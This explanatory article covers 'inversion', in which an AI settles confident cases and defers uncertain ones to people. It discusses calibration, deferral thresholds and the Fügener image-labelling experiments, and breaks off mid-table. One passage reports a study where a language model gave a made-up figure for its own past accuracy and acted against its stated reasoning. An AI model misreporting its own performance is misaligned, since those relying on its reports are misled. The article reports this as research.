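# Inversion in human-AI teams: when the AI passes its uncertain cases to people

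## What inversion is and when it can raise accuracy

Inversion is a division of work in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes each case first, settles the cases where it is confident and passes the rest to a person. The name comes from reversing the usual arrangement, in which a person does the job and consults software when that seems useful. Machine-learning researchers study much the same set-up under the names selective prediction, algorithmic triage and learning to defer. They mostly ask whether the pair gets more cases right than either would alone, a result known as complementarity.

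### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose an insurer has a claims handler, an AI trained on past claims, and 1,000 claims to pay or refuse. It could use any of the four configurations that Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared in an experiment on photographs in *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*. The handler can decide all 1,000 claims alone, or the AI can. In human delegation, the handler looks at each claim first and either decides it or hands it to the AI, whose answer is final. In inversion, the AI goes first and either decides the claim or hands it to the handler, whose answer is final. Each handover by the AI is a deferral. The claims it hands over are the deferred cases, and the rest are the kept cases.

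Inversion is easy to confuse with AI advice, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation but still decides every case. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes two common forms of AI advice. In one, the person sees the recommendation immediately and accepts or rejects it. In the other, the person gives a provisional answer before seeing the recommendation. This reduces over-reliance (accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong) but can also lead experts to ignore an AI that is more accurate than they are. In both forms, the handler still decides all 1,000 claims. The same is true of human review of every output, where the AI drafts each decision and the handler signs or corrects it.

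Under inversion the handler never sees the claims the AI keeps. This saves labour, but it also means that nobody catches the AI's confident mistakes. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, distinguish deferral from advice in similar terms. With deferral, only one of the two parties produces the final judgment on a case, whereas with advice somebody has to combine two judgments into one.

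### McAfee's proposal

The idea of inversion comes out of an older dispute about experts and formulas. In December 2013 Andrew McAfee, a management researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a post on the *Harvard Business Review* site called "Big Data's Biggest Challenge? Convincing People NOT to Trust Their Judgment". He wrote that experts who second-guess a data-driven model "generally do worse than the algorithm alone would" (quoted in SAS's *Are you smarter than an algorithm?*, 2014), and concluded that organisations should turn many of their decisions over to algorithms.

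Fügener and colleagues credit this post with suggesting that the AI should delegate to people. McAfee and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson stated the idea more fully in their 2017 book, *Machine, Platform, Crowd*, which Collins (2018) quotes at length in *People should use their judgment … except they're often lousy at it*. The book's "standard partnership" leaves judgment to people and arithmetic to computers. For some decisions, McAfee and Brynjolfsson wanted "an inversion of the standard partnership", in which analysts quantify the expert's judgment and add it to the calculation as another input.

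They relied on a review by the psychologist William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies that compared experts with formulas in psychology and medicine. The experts did worse in 46% of the studies, about equally well in 48% and better in 6%. They also cited the sociologist Chris Snijders, whose model predicted the outcome of companies' computer purchases better than purchasing managers did. Snijders observed that seeing the model's prediction improved experts' judgment, but that the model alone still did better. If that pattern is general, some of the AI's accuracy is lost when it only advises people.

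In later research, the machine still controls the process, but the person's role changes. In McAfee and Brynjolfsson's version, the handler's opinion of a claim would be one input to the formula that decides it. In the version Fügener and colleagues tested, the handler's decision is final, but only on claims the AI passes to the handler. An early reply to McAfee had suggested a similar change. McAfee opened his post with the rule that human judgment should matter less as data grow, and Kellen (2014) replied in *Big Data Rule 1 As the Amount of Data Goes Up* that the remaining judgment then matters more.

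### Confidence, calibration and the threshold

To divide the claims, the AI needs a confidence for each answer, which is its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. A typical classifier computes a score for every possible answer, say 0.92 for "pay" and 0.08 for "refuse", and picks the answer with the highest score. If the scores behave like probabilities, its confidence in this case is 92%. With a language model, the user can get a confidence by asking for a percentage, or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the most common answer comes back.

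Confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that of the answers given with 80% confidence about 80% are right. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, define it formally for yes-or-no questions. If P(X) is the predicted probability that case X is a "yes", and Y = 1 when it really is one, then calibration means

Pr[Y = 1 | P(X) = p] = p, for every p that the AI predicts.

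The insurer can check this on old claims with known outcomes. It groups the claims by the AI's confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share the AI got right.

More accurate models are not always better calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that image classifiers had become more accurate but worse calibrated over the previous decade. The average confidence of LeNet, an older network, closely matched its accuracy, while the newer and more accurate ResNet had an average confidence well above its accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 language models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

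The AI compares its confidence in each claim with a fixed threshold. It keeps the claim if its confidence is at or above the threshold and passes it to a person otherwise. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this rule to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and passing on a case carries a penalty of λ, between 0 and 1. An answer with confidence p has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so passing has the lower expected penalty whenever p is below 1 − λ.

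Under inversion, λ, the penalty for passing a claim on, is mainly the chance that the handler gets it wrong. If the handler is right 80% of the time, λ is 0.2 and the threshold is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the AI should defer when its confidence is below the handler's accuracy. Fügener and colleagues set their threshold this way, at the average accuracy of people working alone. An insurer that also counts the handler's wages would set it somewhat lower.

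### The accuracy identity

Whether this pays off depends on four quantities. Let *d* be the share of cases that the AI defers, *h* the person's accuracy on those deferred cases, and *a* the accuracy the AI would have had on the same cases if it had kept them. Let *k* be the AI's accuracy on the cases it does keep. Then

team accuracy = (1 − d) × k + d × h

AI accuracy = (1 − d) × k + d × a

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the kept cases, since the AI answers them either way:

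team accuracy − AI accuracy = d × (h − a).

In an invented example, the AI alone would get 850 of the 1,000 claims right. With the threshold at 80%, it defers 200 claims, and it would have gotten 110 of those right. The insurer's two handlers, Ana and Ben, each get 800 right when sorting all 1,000 alone, though not the same 800.

| Right answers | 800 kept claims | 200 deferred claims | All 1,000 |
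|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 740 | 110 | 850 |
| Ana alone | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Ben alone | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Inversion with Ana | 740 | 150 | 890 |
| Inversion with Ben | 740 | 90 | 830 |

With Ana, *h* is 0.75 and *a* is 0.55, so the change is 0.2 × (0.75 − 0.55) = 0.04, a gain of four percentage points over the AI. With Ben, *h* is 0.45 and the change is 0.2 × (0.45 − 0.55) = −0.02, a loss of two points.

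Ana is less accurate than the AI overall, and she is slightly less accurate on the deferred claims (75%) than on the others (81%). She still helps because the AI does far worse than she does on the 200 claims that reach her. The AI handles the other 800, so her weaker record there does not affect the result. The insurer could not have learned this from her overall accuracy, since Ben's is the same.

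Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write the identity as a count of corrections. The net gain from deferring is the number of deferred cases where the person is right and the AI wrong, minus the number where the AI is right and the person wrong. Cases that both get right, or both get wrong, don't affect it. If Ana corrects 60 of the AI's 90 mistakes and spoils 20 of its 110 right answers, the net gain is 40 claims. To calculate this, the insurer has to record what the AI would have answered on the claims it deferred.

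*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) applied the same subtraction to errors in grading retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors on roughly 5.5% of the images and the AI on 4%. Dividing the images between them reduced the rate to about 3.5%. The AI made no errors on about 40% of the images and far more than usual on a small set. Some of the gain came from doctors giving more attention to the harder images once they no longer had to grade the easy ones, which in these data meant that more doctors graded each image. So *h* depends partly on how many doctors grade each deferred case, and a comparison that gives each of these cases three opinions measures the effect of the extra opinions as well as the division of labour.

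### The person and the AI must err on different cases

Fügener and colleagues say that a team gains only if the two parties have complementary skills and each task goes to the party that is better at it. The first requirement fails if the handler is wrong on every claim that the AI gets wrong, and then deferring claims cannot raise accuracy, whichever ones the AI defers.

People often catch a machine's mistake because they have information it lacks. Campagner and colleagues call this a "broken leg" case, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl. In his example, a formula predicts a man's trips to the cinema well until he breaks his leg. In nearly all of the few studies where Grove's experts beat the formula, the experts had been given more data. A handler who can phone the garage has this kind of advantage over an AI that reads only the claim form.

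Shi and colleagues measured how much the errors of people and AI models overlapped on 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether a model was being deceptive or whether a plan of action was unsafe. Panels of three people were right on 62.5% of the questions and the language model Sonnet on 65.3%. Only the panels were right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would therefore have reached 78.0%, even though the panels were less accurate than Sonnet on average. Sonnet's errors overlapped more with those of another model, Gemini, than either model's did with the panels', so people were a better partner for an AI than a second AI was.

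The evidence from forecasting is less favourable. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human and language-model predictions on forecasting and social-science benchmarks and found that the two tended to err in the same direction. Instructing the model to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it. They studied people who weigh an AI's prediction against their own, which is closer to advice than to inversion, but shared errors limit both. However, *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proves that a team can beat both of its members even when both do worse on the same hard cases, as in the example of Ana's 200 claims.

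### The AI must know where it is weak

Even when people and the AI make different errors, deferral helps only if the AI defers the right cases. To do this, the AI needs metaknowledge, or knowledge of which cases it can and cannot solve, and calibration alone does not provide it. An AI that assigns 85% confidence to every claim and gets 85% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no reason to defer one claim before another. For the threshold rule to work, the AI must be less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

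A common measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. Shi and colleagues found 73% for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. They then tested ways of choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, including a fitted threshold on the AI's confidence, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even when the best-performing rule was picked for each combination after the fact, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better of the two parties. People could have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of questions, but confidence did not identify those questions well enough. Recalibrating the scores brought them closer to actual accuracy but did not necessarily make the errors easier to find.

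Overconfidence by itself is the easier fault to manage. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence in answers that were right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two settings. An insurer that sent staff only the claims with confidence below 80% would get too few deferrals from GPT-5.6-sol. It could raise the threshold after a trial on old claims, provided the model's less confident answers were more often wrong.

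The gap can be much wider on unfamiliar work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled 10.3%. Selecting problems the model was optimistic about probably exaggerates the error, but a threshold rule selects the cases the AI keeps in the same way.

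Sometimes a model is more accurate on the cases it is less confident about. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing an author's age from a text, and three of them made more mistakes when they were more confident. If those three had passed their least confident answers to people, they would have handed over the cases they were more likely to get right. The test was a single narrow task, built around a passage whose style is misleading about its author's age, so the result is more a warning about untested uses than an estimate of how common the problem is.

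Peng and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose both parties are perfectly calibrated and a fixed rule turns their two probabilities into one yes-or-no answer. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same party, there are situations in which it does worse than both. The insurer's example shows how if we add a third handler, Cara, who would get 770 of the kept claims right and 90 of the deferred ones, or 860 in all. Inversion with Cara yields 740 + 90 = 830, which is below her 860 and the AI's 850. The AI has correctly identified the claims on which it is less accurate, but Cara is also least accurate on those, and she would have done better than the AI on the claims it kept.

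The AI's confidence contains no information about Cara. The theorem makes an exception for a party that is completely certain, since a calibrated party is never wrong when it is certain. Otherwise, a guarantee requires knowing more about how the two parties' answers relate. That knowledge usually comes from records of both parties' answers to the same cases. Learned deferral uses such records to train the AI to predict whether it or the person is more likely to be right on a given case.

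### People must do as well on deferred cases as the design assumes

Setting a threshold of 80% for Ana and Ben assumes that they will be as accurate on the claims they receive as they are on average over all claims. But rather than a random sample, the AI defers illegible forms and contradictory statements, which people may also find hard. Ana's accuracy falls to 75% on these claims, which leaves a comfortable margin. Ben's falls to 45%, so the same threshold loses money.

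Accuracy may also change once the AI starts passing its uncertain cases to people. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) points out that an earlier deferral system was evaluated on old answers from people who did not know they were part of a human-AI team, and that previous work had not modelled how deferral affects people's accuracy. Being told that the machine was unsure might make a handler more careful or more hesitant. The retina study gives a reason for optimism, since handlers with fewer cases have more time for each.

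Practice matters over time. *Should We Use the Data, Or Should the Data Use Us?* (Lawson, 2014) summarises a follow-up post of January 2014 in which McAfee adopted the view of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that good intuition needs predictable surroundings and long practice with feedback. Anaesthetists see the effects of their decisions at once, while radiologists often never learn whether a reading was right. A handler who receives only the unusual claims, and never hears which refusals were mistaken, is in the radiologist's position. The insurer would do better to keep measuring *h* on the deferred claims than to reuse a figure from when the handler sorted everything.

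## The image-classification experiment that compared all four set-ups

The numbers in the insurance example were invented, but Fügener and colleagues ran experiments in which online workers and an image-recognition AI labelled the same 100 photographs. The AI alone got 77 right. People alone averaged 71.7, and people who could delegate to the AI averaged 74.0. Under inversion, the average was 87.0.

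The team's 2019 working paper covers three experiments with 1,506 people in all. A later manuscript, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, reports two of those experiments and two more from 2021. The final article, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022), appeared in *Information Systems Research*.

### The task and the groups

The photographs came from ImageNet, a public collection of millions of labelled images that researchers use to train and test image-recognition systems. Each person saw a photograph next to ten possible labels and clicked on the label they chose. Each label came with thirteen example pictures, so someone who had never heard of a dog breed could still compare the dogs. An answer was correct if it matched ImageNet's label. The researchers wanted a task that people do well without training, because they thought the results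 would carry over to more specialised work.

The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, then among the best image classifiers. The researchers used the score of its chosen label as its confidence.

In August 2018 the researchers recruited 449 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly divided them into three groups. Everyone received 50 cents plus five cents for each correct answer, and could earn another dollar by guessing their own score to within five photographs. The job took about an hour.

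The first group, of 149 people, labelled all 100 photographs alone. The 154 people in the human-delegation group had an extra button reading "Delegate this question to the AI". If they clicked it, the AI's answer counted as theirs and earned them the same five cents, but they did not see the answer. The researchers had told them at the start how accurate the AI was.

The 146 people in the inversion group labelled all 100 photographs alone, as the first group did. The researchers simulated the AI's deferrals afterwards by pairing it with each person in turn. They used the AI's answer where its confidence was at least 0.717 and the person's answer where it was lower. The threshold was the average accuracy of the first group, so the researchers did not tune it to the people whose answers they combined with the AI's.

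### The results

| Set-up | Average accuracy | Lowest score | Highest score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% | 31% | 100% | 13.2 points |
| Human delegation | 74.0% | 25% | 99% | 10.1 points |
| AI alone | 77.0% | | | |
| Inversion | 87.0% | 71% | 98% | 4.2 points |

Inversion was the only set-up that achieved complementarity. It beat the AI by ten points and people alone by about 15. When people could delegate to the AI, their accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), and remained below the AI's. They would have matched the AI's 77% by delegating all 100 images.

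The researchers also calculated a ceiling of 89.9% by counting a photograph as right whenever either the person or the AI had labelled it correctly. That ceiling is 12.9 points above the AI's own accuracy, and inversion gained ten of those points. The same ceiling applies to human delegation, since a person who delegated exactly the photographs they would have got wrong would also reach it.

Fügener and colleagues expected people and the AI to make different mistakes because people often cannot describe the rules they use to solve a problem, which economists call Polanyi's paradox. A network that learns from examples has to find its own rules, and these will fail on different images. The results support this, at least for this task. On average, people correctly classified 12.9 of the 23 images that the AI got wrong.

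The choice of threshold made little difference. Inversion stayed above 84% at every threshold between 0.65 and 0.81, the range that covers the middle half of people's scores.

The significance tests compare people with people and treat the AI's 77% as a fixed number. If the 100 photographs are a random sample, that figure has a standard error of about four points, and the three-point gap between the AI and human delegation might look different on another 100 photographs. The 13-point gap between inversion and human delegation is much less likely to be due to the choice of photographs.

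### What happened on the deferred photographs

The gain from inversion came entirely from the deferred photographs. The published totals imply that there were 26 to 31 of these. The AI was right on 98.6% of the photographs it kept, which means it made one mistake among 69 to 74 photographs and deferred the rest.

Every person's inversion score includes all the AI's right answers on the photographs it kept. The lowest score was 71, so the AI got at most 71 of those photographs right. It therefore kept at most 72, which narrows the number it deferred to between 28 and 31.

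It made 23 mistakes in total and only one on the kept photographs, so the other 22 were among those it deferred. Subtracting the kept photographs from the totals of 77 for the AI and 87 for inversion gives the rest:

| Deferred | AI right on kept photographs | AI would have been right on deferred | People right on deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 71 of 72 | 6 (21%) | 16 (57%) |
| 29 | 70 of 71 | 7 (24%) | 17 (59%) |
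| 30 | 69 of 70 | 8 (27%) | 18 (60%) |
| 31 | 68 of 69 | 9 (29%) | 19 (61%) |

These are inferences from rounded averages, not figures that Fügener and colleagues report. With 30 deferred photographs, the accuracy identity gives

d × (h − a) = 0.30 × (0.60 − 0.27) ≈ 0.10,

which is the ten-point gain.

People were right on about 59% of the deferred photographs, well below the 71.7% assumed in setting the threshold. If the inversion group was as good overall as the group that worked alone, its accuracy on the kept photographs was about 77%. So the photographs that were hard for the AI were also harder than usual for people. People still helped, as Ana did in the insurance example, because the AI did far worse than they did on these photographs.

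Judging by the ceiling, people could correct about 12 or 13 of the 22 mistakes that the AI deferred. Since the net gain was ten, they must also have gotten two or three cases wrong that the AI would have gotten right.

This also explains how the AI could benefit from people who were bad at the task. Only three of the 146 pairs scored below 77%, and three quarters scored 85% or more. Someone choosing at random among the ten labels would get about three deferred photographs right, for a total score between 71% and 74%. Anyone who did noticeably better than chance would match or improve on the AI, because the AI was right on only six to nine of the deferred photographs. The scores varied so little because the AI's answers to the other 70 or so photographs were the same for every pair.

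### Why human delegation gained so little

People who could delegate photographs to the AI chose the wrong ones to keep. They correctly labelled 74.9% of the photographs they kept, while the AI correctly labelled 98.6% of those it kept under inversion.

The researchers compared how often people delegated each photograph with its difficulty, measured by the share of people working alone who had labelled it correctly. Delegation rose with difficulty among the 59 easier photographs, which at least 70% of those working alone got right. The fitted delegation rate rises from about 2% for a photograph that everybody recognised to 18% for one that 70% recognised. For the 41 harder photographs, the fitted line is almost flat. People delegated a photograph that one person in ten could recognise about as often as one that six in ten could, less than 20% of the time in both cases. Difficulty accounted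 for 53% of the variation in delegation among the easier photographs and 0.2% among the harder ones.

Fügener and colleagues considered three explanations. People might lack metaknowledge and so be unable to tell which photographs they would get wrong. They might not have thought of a good strategy. Or they might dislike handing work to a machine, which earlier researchers had called algorithm aversion.

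To separate these, the researchers recruited 453 more people. All of them could send photographs to the AI, and they had to rate their certainty on each one from 1 (uncertain) to 4 (certain). A baseline group delegated as it liked. A second group was given a rule that imitated the AI's, which was to delegate every photograph they rated 1, 2 or 3 and answer the rest themselves. In the third group, the software enforced the rule by sending every photograph rated below 4 to the AI. The researchers chose this cutoff because their pre-tests suggested that people beat the AI's 77% only when they gave the highest rating.

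| Group | People | Photographs delegated | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 150 | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 157 | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 146 | 33.5% | 77.5% |

The rule more than doubled delegation but had a small effect on accuracy. Enforcing it raised accuracy by 2.7 points over the baseline, which was only just significant (p = 0.048). Explaining it raised accuracy by 1.9 points, which was not significant (p = 0.21). Both groups were about as accurate as the AI, and neither was significantly better.

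Part of the problem was that people's certainty hardly varied with difficulty among the hard photographs, although among the easy ones it rose as the photographs got easier. In the baseline group, the fitted line gives an average certainty rating of about 2.7 for a photograph that almost nobody recognised and 2.9 for one that 70% recognised. So people who followed the rule faithfully still sent the AI a poor selection of the hard photographs. In the 2019 paper, Fügener and colleagues wrote that people "did not know what they did not know", and they concluded that this lack of metaknowledge was the main obstacle.

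### How far metaknowledge explains the result

That phrase is too strong, because people in the baseline group were right more often when they were more certain. On the photographs they kept, they were right 43% of the time at a certainty of 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4. Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, in *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, found the same on a nearly identical task, where people working without AI advice gave their wrong answers an average rating of 2.96 and their right ones 3.52.

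People's metaknowledge was much weaker than the AI's. When the rule was enforced, people kept about two thirds of the photographs, close to the share that the AI kept under inversion. But if the baseline figure is a guide, people were wrong on about one in eight of the photographs they kept, while the AI was wrong on about one in 70 of those it kept.

The same ratings also point to poor strategy. The 43% refers to photographs that people decided to keep. They had told the researchers that they were uncertain, and they knew that the AI was right 77% of the time, but they answered anyway. They failed to act on metaknowledge they did have. A rule can fix this kind of failure, and fixing it added two or three points.

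Another part of the explanation may be that the photographs people delegated were also hard for the AI. If people in the enforced group were right on 87% of the photographs they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of those it received, because

0.665 × 0.87 + 0.335 × 0.59 ≈ 0.775.

The 87% comes from a different group, so this is a rough estimate. But it suggests that even people with good metaknowledge would have gained less from delegating than the AI's overall accuracy implies, because delegating a photograph they would get wrong helps only if the AI gets it right.

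The evidence against algorithm aversion is mixed. People delegated more when they were less certain, and far more once they had a rule, which counts against aversion. But people in the enforced group seem to have inflated their certainty ratings. They averaged about 3.2 on the hardest photographs, compared with 2.7 in the baseline group, and the researchers suggest that some claimed to be certain so that the photograph would not be passed to the software. That looks like reluctance to delegate, although they may simply have preferred to do the task they had signed up for.

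### Feedback did not help

If people misjudge their own ability, showing them their mistakes might correct this. The researchers tried it twice.

In the 2019 paper, 604 people labelled 100 photographs in two halves. During the first half, some of them learned after each photograph whether they had been right and what the correct answer was. During the second half, some people from both groups could delegate. Feedback had no measurable effect. Among those who could delegate, people given feedback scored 77% and delegated 20% of the photographs, while those given none scored 76% and delegated 19%.

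In this experiment, the option to delegate raised accuracy by 5.4 points, from about 71% to 76%, and the effect was highly significant. But the later manuscript leaves the experiment out, and the published abstract says that people "did not benefit from delegation to the AI". Together, the team's experiments suggest that people gained modestly from being able to delegate but never did better than the AI.

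The second attempt, in February 2021, involved 289 people. This time the feedback group saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the right answer after every photograph, so they could also learn how good the AI was. The feedback group scored 54.4% and delegated 12.4% of the photographs, compared with 53.4% and 12.0% for the group without feedback. Neither difference was significant.

These scores are some 20 points below those of the 2018 participants in the same set-up. Fügener and colleagues attribute the drop to careless work on Mechanical Turk during the pandemic, which other researchers had also noticed. With an AI at 77%, these people had much more to gain from delegating than the 2018 participants, yet half of them delegated no more than one photograph in 100. Workers who click through the labels as fast as they can may not read the feedback either, so we can learn little from the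 experiment about whether feedback would help someone who was paying attention. Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues (2022) later had a more encouraging result with 560 people. In *Calibrating Users' Mental Models for Delegation to AI*, they found that combining feedback with the AI's certainty can improve performance.

### Inversion on blurred photographs

In the main experiment the AI worked on the kind of image it had learned from. Its confidence might be less useful on unfamiliar material, so in January 2021 the researchers repeated the comparison with the photographs at a lower resolution.

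Blurring the photographs lowered the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. The 150 people who worked alone averaged 48.1% on the blurred photographs, not far below people's scores on sharp ones a month later, so the blurring probably affected people much less than the AI. Another group could delegate photographs to the AI, but delegated only 7.6% of them and averaged 51.2%.

The researchers then simulated inversion with thresholds from 0, where the AI answers everything, to 1, where people do. Accuracy peaked at about 63%, at a threshold of 0.50, which was nine points above the AI alone and 15 above people alone. The researchers chose this threshold after seeing the results, which makes the figure slightly optimistic, but inversion beat both the AI and people at nearly every threshold below 0.95. The best threshold was also close to people's average accuracy, as the simple rule predicts.

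So the AI's confidence remained useful when its accuracy fell by 23 points, and the gain from deferring was about the same as before. But blurring is a mild kind of unfamiliarity, because every photograph still showed something the AI had learned to recognise, and people chose from the same ten labels. The experiment did not test objects outside the AI's categories, which a classifier has to label wrongly, possibly with high confidence.

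### Nobody worked under inversion

The researchers calculated the inversion results from answers that people gave while working alone. These people did not know that an AI was involved, and they saw easy photographs mixed in with the hard ones throughout the hour. The researchers chose this design so that differences between the set-ups would come from how they divided the work, not from changes in how people labelled. The experiment therefore measured how well people's existing answers complement the AI's, but not how people perform when an AI sends them only the photographs it is unsure about.

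Recent work suggests the two could differ. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested people on cases that learned deferral had selected. When most of the deferred cases belonged to one class, participants were less accurate on that class. An exploratory analysis suggested that after a long run of identical answers, they began to doubt the pattern and switched to a wrong answer. A simulation like Fügener's assumes that people's accuracy on a case does not depend on which other cases they receive, and the drop in accuracy contradicts that assumption.

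This effect was probably small for the photographs, since their labels varied and long runs of the same answer would be rare. It matters more for the insurance claims, which have only two possible answers. If the AI passed Ana mainly claims that ought to be refused, she might start approving some because she had refused so many in a row.

Workload could change the result in the opposite direction. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person whose accuracy depends on how many cases they have already handled, and assumes that cases the AI handles do not tire them. If so, people who labelled only the 30 or so deferred photographs would be fresher than the participants who labelled 100, and the simulation would understate inversion. But the fatigue in that study is itself simulated. Thirty hard photographs in a row might tire people more than the same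 thirty spread among easy ones, or might interest them more. Fügener and colleagues suggest that people might be more motivated when given mainly challenging images, but their experiment could not test this.

These effects would have to be very large to reverse the main result. People were right on 16 to 19 of the deferred photographs. They would have to get ten of those wrong before inversion did no better than the AI alone, and 13 wrong before it fell to the 74% that human delegation achieved. It would be surprising if working under inversion made people that much less accurate on a task this simple. The size of the gain is much less certain, and a real trial could easily have produced a gain of five points or 12.

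### Ten labels for people and 1,000 for the AI

People chose among ten labels, one of which was always right, while the AI almost certainly chose among all 1,000 it had learned. The 2019 paper says that the AI was trained on 1,000 classes and answered with the highest-scoring one. It also reports that the right label was outside the AI's top five for 6% of the photographs, and that this and the 23% error rate are in line with other published results for the network. Taudien and colleagues used the same AI on 100 ImageNet photographs, also reported 77% accuracy, and state that it scored 1,000 classes.

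People chose from ten labels while the AI chose from 1,000, which gave people information that the AI did not have. By guessing at random, a person would be right 10% of the time and the AI 0.1% of the time.

Giving the AI the same ten labels as people could only have raised its accuracy. If the right label has the highest score out of 1,000, it also has the highest score out of any ten that include it, so no right answer would become wrong. The AI would also correct a wrong answer whenever the ten labels left out every label that had outscored the right one. With the same options as people, it would therefore have been at least 77% accurate.

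How much higher it would have been depends on how the researchers picked the nine wrong labels. For 17 of the AI's 23 mistakes, the right label was among its five highest-scoring ones, so at most four wrong labels scored higher. If the nine were picked at random, they would rarely have included any of those four, and the AI would have corrected most of its mistakes. If they were picked because they were similar to the right label, they would often have included the one the AI had wrongly chosen. The 2019 paper's example, in which people had to tell a poodle apart from other dogs, suggests that the labels were similar, but there would still have been some increase.

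Some of the ten-point gain therefore reflects the shorter list of labels rather than anything people saw in the photographs that the AI missed. An AI with ten options would also have been more confident, since it could ignore its scores for the other 990 labels, and would have deferred fewer photographs. The comparison between inversion and human delegation is less affected by this problem because both used the same AI with the same 1,000 labels, and a better AI would also have raised the scores of people who delegated to it.

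In a workplace, someone or something would have to draw up the list. The AI could pass on its five best guesses with each photograph. Based on the figures above, these would have included the right label for at least 79% of the deferred photographs. For the rest, people would have had no right option to choose, so their overall accuracy would presumably have been lower than in the experiment.

### Faults in the answer key

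ImageNet's labels are sometimes wrong or incomplete. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) relabelled the images in 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. About 5% of these images showed nothing from any ImageNet class, and about 40% needed more than one label. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) gives the example of a photograph labelled as a pier that shows a suspension bridge and a cliff.

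Someone who recognised the bridge and chose "suspension bridge" from the ten labels with full certainty would have been marked wrong. In the researchers' analysis, this person would count as overconfident and as someone who should have delegated. The AI is less exposed to this problem because it learned from ImageNet's labels and may have picked up their writers' habits.

If the 100 photographs were typical, about five had no right answer, and others may have had a second reasonable answer on the list. These flaws could account for some of the 13% of cases in which people were certain and wrong, and some of the 10% of photographs that neither people nor the AI got right. They might also help explain why certainty was unrelated to difficulty on the hard photographs, since a mislabelled picture of a bridge would look easy to everyone but be recorded as very hard. But they probably don't explain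 why people kept photographs they rated as uncertain.

### An old model and untrained workers

GoogLeNet Inception v3 dates from the mid-2010s, so the comparison between its 77% and people's 71.7% is now of historical interest. The experiment is still useful for showing how the division of labour worked. The AI's mistakes were concentrated in the photographs it was least confident about, and people corrected about half of them.

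How far this applies to other AI systems depends on their metaknowledge. The published article's summary attributes good metaknowledge to modern AI in general. The 2019 paper supports this by noting that GoogLeNet's average confidence was 0.766 and that it got 77 photographs right. That match is weak evidence, because an average does not show which answers had low confidence. Stronger evidence is that accuracy was 98.6% on the kept photographs and only 21% to 29% on the deferred ones, though this comes from one network on one kind of task. *Collaborative Intelligence in Sequential Experiments* (2024), a study of drug discovery, repeats the finding that AI typically has good metaknowledge, but notes that an AI can be overconfident when people apply it carelessly.

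Language models that decide for themselves when to defer have been less reliable. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), models played a game in which they could answer a question or delegate it to a teammate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 tracked the teammate's 40% accuracy reasonably well, but it sometimes gave a made-up figure for its own earlier accuracy and sometimes made a choice that contradicted the reasoning it had just given. xAI's Grok 3 tended to delegate without giving a convincing reason. GoogLeNet did not decide when to defer, because the researchers compared its scores with a fixed number.

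The participants were also not typical of people who would work under inversion in a hospital or an insurance company. Fügener and colleagues argue that the results should still carry over, citing research in which training improved metaknowledge only slightly and experienced people were sometimes worse than beginners at judging their own knowledge. But they list the use of untrained workers on a general task as a limitation, and recommend repeating the comparison with dedicated workers and decisions with serious consequences.

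## Teams in which the person decides when to use the AI

In Fügener and colleagues' experiments, people who could delegate photographs to the AI never did better than the AI alone. Most research on human-AI teams also leaves the person in charge, usually with an AI that gives advice, and the average result is similar. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

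### The average over 106 experiments

The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, error and text quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the photograph experiment, where people working alone had a standard deviation of 13.2 points, a *g* of −0.23 would be a loss of about three points.

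| Comparison | Results pooled | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
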